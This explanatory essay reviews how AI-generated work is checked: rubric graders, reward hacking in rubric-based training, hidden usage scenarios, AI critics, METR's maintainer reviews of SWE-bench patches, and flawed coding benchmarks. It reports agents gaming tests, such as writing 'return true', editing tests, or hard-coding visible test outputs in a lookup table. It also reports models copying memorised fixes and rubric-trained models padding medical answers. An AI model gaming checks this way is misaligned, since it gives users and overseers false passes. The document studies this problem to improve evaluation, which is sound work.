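| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
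| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points, so the new version separates these models much better. SWE-2, apparently Cognition's own model judging by its name, dropped from third place to sixth. This suggests that the company did not design the new criteria to favor its own model.

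Stricter criteria are only one reason for the lower scores. The tasks include 43% more blockers than those in version 1.1, but their reference solutions also change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the codebases are 25% larger. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security fixes.

Many of the new criteria assess what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, the prompt might report a bug in one part of the program when a similar part nearby has the same bug. A patch that fixes only the reported bug does what the prompt literally says, but it fails. These criteria cover some parts of the goal that the prompt leaves out and that a test written from the prompt alone would miss.

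In 80% of FrontierCode's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, compared with 60% in version 1.0. Cognition reports that its audits often found rare cases that the merged code handled wrongly. In one project, an AI agent discovered a security hole, which the company reported to the maintainers. Writing out the requirements and testing them therefore caught faults that ordinary human review had missed. But these findings also suggest that the criteria are stricter than maintainers are in practice, so a real project might have merged a patch that fails FrontierCode.

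### Turning a complaint into a criterion

Most organisations can't spend 40 hours on each task, but they can use the same method on a smaller scale, starting from work that reviewers have already rejected. Suppose a charity uses an AI system to write one-page summaries of reports for its trustees. The director keeps sending summaries back with comments such as "I had to read this twice" and "What do you want from us?"

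An editor compares ten of these rejected summaries with ten that the director accepted. The rejected summaries have sentences that are easy to follow, but the decision that the trustees have to make comes near the end, so "unclear" was a poor name for the fault. The editor turns this finding into a yes-or-no question: "Does the summary say what the trustees have to decide?"

All ten rejected summaries pass, because each one mentions the decision somewhere. The editor changes the question to "Do the first two sentences say what the trustees have to decide?" Nine of the rejected summaries now fail, but so do two of the accepted ones, which don't call for a decision. With a third version, which begins "If the trustees have to decide something", all ten accepted summaries pass and nine of the ten rejected ones fail. The remaining rejected summary passes because it states the decision in its second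 sentence, but that sentence is 70 words long. The editor could add a rule about long sentences, but it may be better to wait and see whether the fault comes up again.

The question still needs a trial on new summaries, because the editor fitted it to these twenty. The director also has to say whether a late decision would make an otherwise excellent summary unacceptable, because the item should be a blocker only if it would.

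The final question is narrower than "Is the summary clear?", and two readers are more likely to answer it the same way. But it covers only one kind of unclear summary, so the editor will have to add to the rubric whenever the director rejects something for a new reason.

### Meeting a criterion in letter only

A system could satisfy the editor's question by opening every summary with "The trustees must decide what to do about the attached report." A person would see through this at once, but an automated judge might not.

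In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which an automated judge decided that an answer met a criterion and three stronger AI models all disagreed. In 36% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For instance, a criterion might require a dose and a warning, and the judge would accept the dose alone. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or did not support. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but made a different or vaguer point than the criterion required. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

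These cases come from a reinforcement learning experiment in which the rubric also supplied the training reward. In this kind of training, a system produces several answers to each question, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the reward for passing a test as a rubric with a single item. Longer rubrics extend the method to subjects such as medicine, where no test can settle whether an answer is good.

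Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria that the judge providing the reward had newly marked as satisfied. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising, but so did the share of these new passes that were false. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the new passes in medicine at first and 65% later. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

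A better judge helped a great deal. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. But when strong judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, they preferred the trained model's if they used the rubric and the original's if they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content and left out important faults.

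### Sums of criteria as training rewards

The usual reward in training is a plain weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of this reward on medical advice. After training, the language model Qwen3-4B's score on rubrics specific to each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the training did not use fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria include whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

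When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text.

The researchers found the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. Mentioning an extra item, such as a possible diagnosis, without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. An answer could therefore omit its most important recommendation and still score higher by mentioning an extra item.

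They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the scores were combined. When a group of related criteria counted only if the answer met them all, training recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. This applies the idea behind the blocker rule within each group. The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the plain sum, and raised the score on the question-specific rubrics to 35.0. A larger model improved from 29.5 to 45.8.

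Even so, the smaller model stayed well below the 54.1 it had scored before training, partly because the untrained model gave cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required. Supporters of holistic review can also cite a version of the experiment in which the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave a single score. That version recovered nearly 40% of the loss, while ProRubric's gain of 10.8 points recovered about 38%. All these scores come from automated judges, and no physician read the answers.

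The two experiments lead to different advice. If rubrics fail because they omit important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, rubric writers should write more and better criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that the method of combining criteria matters even when the list stays the same, but regrouping recovered only a third of the loss, so omitted faults could still explain much of the rest. The remedies can also conflict. ProRubric has the judge give one verdict on a group of requirements, and judges often pass such compound items when an answer meets only some of the requirements. Scoring each requirement separately and then applying the blocker rule would avoid this, but it would also wrongly fail more answers.

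Rubric rewards work well for some tasks. In the same study, training on a plain sum raised the small model's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, and its score on one writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6. Two automated judges that compared the writing without a rubric preferred the trained model's work almost every time. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewarding closed problems by their answers and open questions by rubrics worked better than either reward alone. The damage was clearest in medicine, where one missing decision can make the rest of an answer worthless.

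Several teams now treat the rubric as something to repair, as the charity's editor did. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks it for defects before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. To test whether a model is learning to satisfy the training judge without meeting the criteria, the researchers have both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers on unfamiliar tasks, then count the criteria that only the training judge accepts.

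FrontierCode searched for loopholes in its rubrics by hand and with Devin, a much weaker test than thousands of training steps. A developer who used such a rubric as a reward would have to measure its false passes again on the trained system's work.

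## The case for relying less on human review

Holistic review and written criteria both need people who examine the work closely, or at least notice when a rubric lets bad work through. Some critics doubt that people can keep this up. In The Renegade Coder's *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward*, the lecturer and programmer Jeremy Grifski discusses lawyers who got caught citing court cases that an AI system had invented. He argues that nobody knows how many similar errors got through, so the ones that were caught don't prove that human checking works.

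In a hypothetical example from the consultancy BCG, an organisation expects its AI system to get 20% of answers wrong, but its reviewers flag only 5%. Even if every flag is correct, 15 of every 95 answers that pass review are wrong, so review has cut the error rate only from 20% to about 16%. A manager who counts the flags would still see reviewers catching mistakes every day.

Attention also tends to fall as the volume of work rises. BCG says reviewers who see a long run of correct answers come to trust the system and check less, especially when efficiency targets leave them little time. Grifski admits he only skims other programmers' changes, because he trusts the author to have been careful and the tests to have verified the behaviour. The programmer Kent Beck recalls feeling both relieved and uneasy when colleagues approved his code, and wondering whether anyone had read it. These accounts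 are based on experience rather than measurement. CodeRabbit's *Nobody is going to read the code* predicts that human review will become untenable within a year, but the company sells AI review tools.

A cursory review can do harm, because it reassures people who might otherwise have checked the work themselves. BCG cites a December 2023 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union found that credit decisions officially made by people were effectively automated, because those people routinely relied on a computer-generated score alone. Software Maxims' *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* mentions tentative evidence that people who review AI-written code find fewer defects but are more confident that they have found them all.

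BCG itself concludes that organisations should design human review better. It suggests planting errors among the answers to see whether reviewers flag them. This estimates how much reviewers miss, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

People who want to rely less on human review disagree about what should replace it. Lahiri and the software company StrongDM want stronger verification instead of having people read the work. A team at OpenAI has AI critics do nearly all its code review. Grifski rejects both AI critics and human review, and sees no place for generative AI in work like his.

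### Hidden usage scenarios

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team that three engineers founded in July 2025 at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who may use a company's systems. The team's rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. Its agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing "return true" to pass a narrow test.

For example, an agent might be asked to write a function that decides whether a person may open a file. A unit test checks that the function returns "true" for Ana, who has permission. The agent can read the test, run it after every change and keep revising until the code passes. A function that always returns "true" would pass. If an engineer adds a test for Ben, who has no permission, the agent can write code that returns the expected answers for those two names. It may also be able to edit the tests.

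StrongDM instead uses scenarios, stories about what a user does with the whole program from start to finish. For Ana, the process could look like this:

1. An engineer writes the story. Ana joins the finance team, asks for the budget file in the company chat and opens it once her manager approves. Later she leaves the company and tries to open it again.
2. The team keeps the story outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't read or change it.
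3. An AI agent plays Ana and goes through these steps in the real program, which runs against copies of services such as Slack and Google Drive.
4. A language model looks at what happened and judges whether it would satisfy the customer.
5. The team repeats this for many scenarios and calculates the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy calls this share "satisfaction".

The function that always returns "true" now fails, because it lets Ana open the budget after she has left. Hidden scenarios remove only some false passes.

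| False pass | Unit test the agent can see | Hidden usage scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The code returns the expected answer without doing the work | Passes | Usually fails |
| The agent changes the test to suit the code | Passes | The agent has no access to the scenario |
| Each feature works alone, but they don't work together | Passes | Fails if a scenario combines them |
| The author of the check misunderstood what the customer wanted | Passes | Passes |
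| The program works, but its code is hard to maintain | Passes | Passes |

The copied services let StrongDM run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services. Willison (2026) confirms part of this account in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. He visited the team in October 2025 and saw working copies of half a dozen services, with simulated users testing the software. But neither he nor McCarthy reports how many faults customers later found. The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, and Willison says an extra $20,000 a month per engineer would make the approach far less interesting to him.

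### How much hidden tests catch

An experiment at the company Weco AI gives better evidence that hidden checks find false passes. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-format reader to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agents could see an average of 59 tests of individual features. The researchers hid about 93 more that combined those features as a real user would. The hidden tests added no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

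In a task to build a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. One agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had separate code for each feature, so when a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code could not find the columns the join had added.

Another agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software that chose between versions used only the visible score, so it kept the table.

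The difference between scores on visible and hidden tests tended to grow with program size. Among the worst cases (the 90th percentile), it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size alone predicted it poorly. Zhao and colleagues call this a "reward hacking gap", but most of it came from programs whose parts didn't work together, and deliberate cheating was rare. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of cheating, although the person who receives the program gets a false pass either way.

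Showing the agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features cut it from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Why a scenario is still a specification

Someone still has to think of the scenarios. If the engineer forgets that employees change departments, a program that lets Ana keep the budget file after she moves to marketing can score 100% satisfaction. Supporters of holistic review make the same objection to rubrics. StrongDM still relies on people to define what the system should do and which situations it must handle.

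Formal proof has this limit too. A proof covers every possible input, not just those somebody chose to test, so it can find faults that no scenario would reach. But it shows only that the program meets its specification. The program that always returned an empty list met the specification GPT-4 had written for it, and a proof would have confirmed that.

Supporters of written criteria object that a language model's idea of a satisfied user is no more explicit than a human reviewer's. An average can also hide a serious fault. If one scenario in 200 always ends with a former employee reading the budget, satisfaction can still be 99.5%, so a team would need to let that failure alone block release. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that there is no industry standard for a good enough score, and that agents may learn to raise the score without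 serving the user. Hiding the scenarios from the agents makes this harder, but agents that keep revising until the score is high are still working towards the scenarios, even without reading them.

### AI critics

Another way to reduce human reading is to have one AI model look for faults in another's work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), when models were much weaker. They trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. They then paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so the faults were known. Other programmers from the same pool reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per piece, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters also preferred AI-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on mistakes that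 ChatGPT had made by itself.

CriticGPT also reported many more bugs that did not exist. People who edited its comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. This supports using critics before human review more than using them to replace it. The test also covered only short pieces of code, and inserted bugs differ from those that AI models produce naturally.

The researchers then ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating. This is direct evidence for Grifski's point about uncaught errors, but part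 of the difference between the two rates exists because the critic had selected suspicious answers.

By 2026, a team at OpenAI was using AI critics on a working product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a few engineers produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The coding agent reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and revises until they all approve. Human review is optional. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI, and the team accepted that some faults would get through because it could correct them easily. Lopopolo says that this would be irresponsible in a slower-moving project, and that the team does not yet know whether the code will stay coherent over years. Tessl, reporting on a talk with Lopopolo, says the team came to trust the code's quality out of necessity, when changes arrived faster than the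 engineers could review them. The team needed an alternative to reading every change, but that need isn't evidence that agent review works.

### The worker-critic loop

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent to the Remote Labor Index. This agent, also an AI critic, opens the files made by the first agent, the worker, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The worker keeps revising until the critic approves the result or the budget runs out.

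The Center introduced the critic because workers tend to be too optimistic about their own output. Anthropic found the same problem when agents confidently praised work that a person would call obviously mediocre. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes how the company gave planning, production and evaluation to separate agents.

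The Center says that the loop helps agents turn a larger budget into better work. But it doesn't report scores without the critic, or how often the critic approved work that people then rejected. The published results still allow a rough estimate. The Center set the budgets so that most projects would finish before the money ran out. If the critic approved only half of Fable 5's 240 projects, at least 82 of those 120 approvals were false passes, because people accepted only 38 of all 240. For GPT-5.5, whose work people accepted on 15 projects, the number would be at least 105. The critic's comments may still improve drafts that remain below the client's standard, but its approval is weak evidence that the work is good enough.

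### Shared blind spots

An AI critic may miss a fault for the same reason the worker made it. GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture shows the risk, because a critic that can't use 3D software properly will see only the attractive picture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

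This limits how much an organisation can gain by adding critics. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for *n* judges with an average correlation *r* gives the same result:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

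With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. Using another type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built to give verdicts.

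AI critics can be useful even when they share blind spots with the model they review. CriticGPT found many of ChatGPT's mistakes, although both belonged to the same family of models. Human reviewers can also share blind spots, and unlike AI critics, they get tired. Many teams have settled on a compromise, described by Osmani, in which an AI reviews the work first and a person then decides whether to approve it. This keeps the human check, but the person may approve whatever the AI has passed.

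### Not generating the work

Grifski argues that using one model to check another only postpones the problem. He also argues that reviewing can't replace doing the work, because people who only review lose the skill they need to review well. He says he writes little code now and that his own ability has almost certainly declined.

A milder version of this view rejects AI-generated work only when checking it costs too much. Suppose that a person needs *w* hours to do a job, checking the AI system's attempt takes *c* hours, and a share *p* of the attempts are usable. If the person has to do the job from scratch after every rejection, using the system takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*w* hours on average. It saves time only if

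*c* < *pw*.

If a report takes three hours to write by hand, an AI-generated one takes two hours to check, and half the AI-generated reports have to be rewritten by hand, the average is 3.5 hours per report. Writing every report by hand would be quicker. BCG similarly advises companies to include review time in the business case and drop a project that no longer pays.

The same calculation shows how much useful work a general refusal would give up. On the Remote Labor Index, three reviews take about 34 minutes, and the average project takes a professional 28.9 hours. At the launch success rate of 2.5%, the AI system's successes would have saved at most about 43 minutes per project, since most were on cheaper projects, and review would have used up most or all of that time. At 41.3%, the successes would save nearly 12 hours per project if the successful projects are of average length. This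 is a reasonable assumption because the Center for AI Safety found in July that success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer.

An ordinary client has no reference work to compare the result with, so checking may take longer than it did on the index. The formula also leaves out the harm from false passes. An invented case in a court filing can harm a client far more than the lawyer's saved hours were worth, whereas the town council can replace a bad map symbol the next day.

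## How much passing work people reject

An organisation that wants to do less human review needs to know how many false passes its automated checks produce. The council example, with 44 useless icons among 80, was hypothetical, but METR has twice measured false passes in software. It had people read AI-written patches and compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' tests.

### Fifteen patches read by hand

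In August 2025, METR tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had already resolved these issues, each in 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. They had also written tests for their solutions, which METR ran on the agent's patches. The agent could not see these tests.

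The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then picked one run at random for each issue and read the patches from 15 of those runs. They judged that the project could not merge any of the 15 without substantial further work.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the result is mostly about patches that had already failed them. Reviewers rejected all four, but this is weak evidence about false passes. Even if reviewers accepted 53% of passing patches in the long run, they would reject four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47<sup>4</sup>).

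| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| The patch lacks adequate tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

The tests were good at detecting whether the code worked. On the other four rows, the patches that passed did not do much better than those that failed, although only large differences would show up in a sample this small.

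In one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which can consist of several symbols. Its function passed all 26 tests, and the reviewer considered that it worked the same as the human version. But it was longer than the human version, duplicated work that another function in the project already did, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. The reviewer estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

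Tests can also catch what a reader might overlook. On another issue, the agent wrote a short, plausible patch that handled a new kind of data type by looking up its underlying type. The patch ignored any special rule a user had registered for the new type, so two tests failed.

METR estimated that the four patches that passed would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an average issue. A patch that passes despite its faults can therefore still save work if somebody notices them. The estimate is rough because METR's staff made it by comparing each patch with the human one, without input from the projects' maintainers.

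### Four maintainers and 95 issues

METR dealt with several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses only tests to grade patches for 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The models that wrote the patches were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

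The researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the fix. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, where they normally do this work. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch came to something they would merge. The researchers did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch, though maintainers might sometimes have guessed from the style.

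The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports 296 AI-written patches in the study. This total is correct, but it includes 31 patches that had failed the tests. Only the 265 passing patches from the five models can be false passes.

### The correction for strict reviewers

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers this strict would reject some AI-written patches that a real project would have merged, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected score of 50%.

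The researchers report an average gap between the tests' verdicts and the maintainers' of 34.9 percentage points without the correction and 24.2 points with it. Because these figures differ only in whether the correction was applied, readers can also use them to approximate the other averages in the table.

| Average over the five models | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass the tests | 58% | 58% |
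| Attempts that a maintainer accepts | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Share of passing patches that a maintainer rejects | 60% | 42% |

After correction, METR puts the rejection rate at roughly half of passing patches. The uncorrected rate of 60% is closer to what an agent's user would have experienced with these four reviewers, who also rejected 32% of the human patches. The corrected rate is a better estimate of how much passing work falls below the standard that projects apply in practice.

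The correction assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose that a share *m* of a model's patches is good enough to merge, and that maintainers accept 68% of those and a share *q* of the others. The acceptance rate is then

*a* = 0.68*m* + *q*(1 − *m*).

METR's method sets *q*, the share of bad patches that maintainers accept, to zero. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good enough, so the corrected figure of 50% would be too high.

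The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the corrected value of the 34% anywhere from about 42% to 62%. The researchers' margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have accepted some human patches because they recognised them from their own projects, which would make the 68% baseline too high and the correction too small.

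The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so it is unclear whether pytest's larger gap reflects higher project standards or a stricter reviewer.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main groups. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

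The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more attempts passed the tests but failed on code quality, so the share that maintainers accepted barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

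To test whether the maintainers were mostly objecting to style, the researchers tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so of every 100 attempts, roughly 11 passed the tests and needed only finishing touches, while about 24 passed but needed more work.

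### One attempt without feedback

In this study a rejection was a request for changes, but the agents, like those on the Remote Labor Index, had only one attempt and received no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the code quality problems.

The maintainers also lacked their usual live test and formatting tools, which no longer ran on the old versions of the projects. They knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made some maintainers look less carefully for bugs. Their instructions to ignore missing tests clearly favoured the agents. All four passing patches in the 2025 study lacked adequate tests, so requiring them would probably have led to more rejections.

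The issues were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. Larger patches can contain more faults that tests miss, so the share of false passes may well be higher on larger tasks.

### Whether the gap is closing

The researchers also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

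| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizon based on the tests rises with each model, while the horizon based on maintainers' judgments goes up and down. But the benchmark's tasks do not vary much in length, so several of these values are extrapolations, and METR warns against drawing a trend from them.

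The acceptance rates give slightly better evidence. After the correction, maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, so the gap was widening if it was changing at all. The standard error is 5.5 points, so there is a fair chance that the difference is noise. When the researchers kept only models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's issues, the gap appeared to narrow.

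The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a model would need between 8 and 17 months to make up a sevenfold difference and produce acceptable patches for 50-minute tasks. But the horizon measured by the tests would also grow during that time, so the sevenfold difference could remain, in which case a pass would be no more trustworthy than before.

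Other evidence suggests that newer models do better work, but it does not show how many of their passing patches people reject. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), recent models speed up software developers, while models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR now considers its measurement method unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the trial. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the raw data suggest.

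Programmers' impressions differ. The essay *November Inflection* (2026) dates an important change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Andrei Maxim, a developer interviewed by LeadDev, noticed fewer silly mistakes with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 but did not see code quality double. Neither FrontierCode's scores nor the rising acceptance of freelance work on the Remote Labor Index shows what share of passing work is bad.

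Agents now submit many patches to open-source software, but records from these live projects don't easily fill the gap. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes by five coding agents. Projects merged many of them, but closed a substantial fraction unmerged or left them open. Common reasons included failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also workflow and timing, which may have little to do with the quality of the patch.

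A merge is also ambiguous, because a person may have repaired the patch first. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 agent submissions by hand, concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to assess an agent. Repeating METR's experiment would avoid both problems, because its reviewers judge the patch as the agent left it.

### Tests that reject correct work

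METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers found acceptable work on only one issue (3.7%). However, the researchers did not choose these patches at random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

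OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more reason to worry about false fails. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems and keep 500. In the new audit, it examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the problems (59.4%).

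In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require implementation details that a programmer could reasonably choose differently. One problem is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the description. A correct patch that gives the function another name fails before any test of the diagram can run.

In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description does not mention. For example, one programmer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check for all three, so an agent that does exactly what it is asked fails.

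The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where false fails are most likely to turn up. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may contain more.

This is compatible with the low acceptance rate among the 31 failing patches, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong, and the maintainers also rejected working patches for bad code. Even a much higher rate would not remove the gap. About 42 attempts in 100 failed the tests, so if maintainers accepted 19% of those, their uncorrected acceptance rate would rise by 8 points and the gap would shrink from 35 points to 27.

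False fails do not offset false passes for the person who receives the work. If a benchmark fails ten good patches and passes ten bad ones, its overall score is correct, but the patches that passed still include ten bad ones.

Some passes also depended on memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some problems, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning named a parameter that the tests required but the description did not ask for, and the software version that introduced it. A model without that knowledge could write an equally good patch and fail the tests.

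OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI had reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts identified 249 (34.1%).

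The methods differed most on tests so weak that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was very unlikely to find such tests, because it started from problems that a model kept failing.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with the higher score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer's independent audit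 of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

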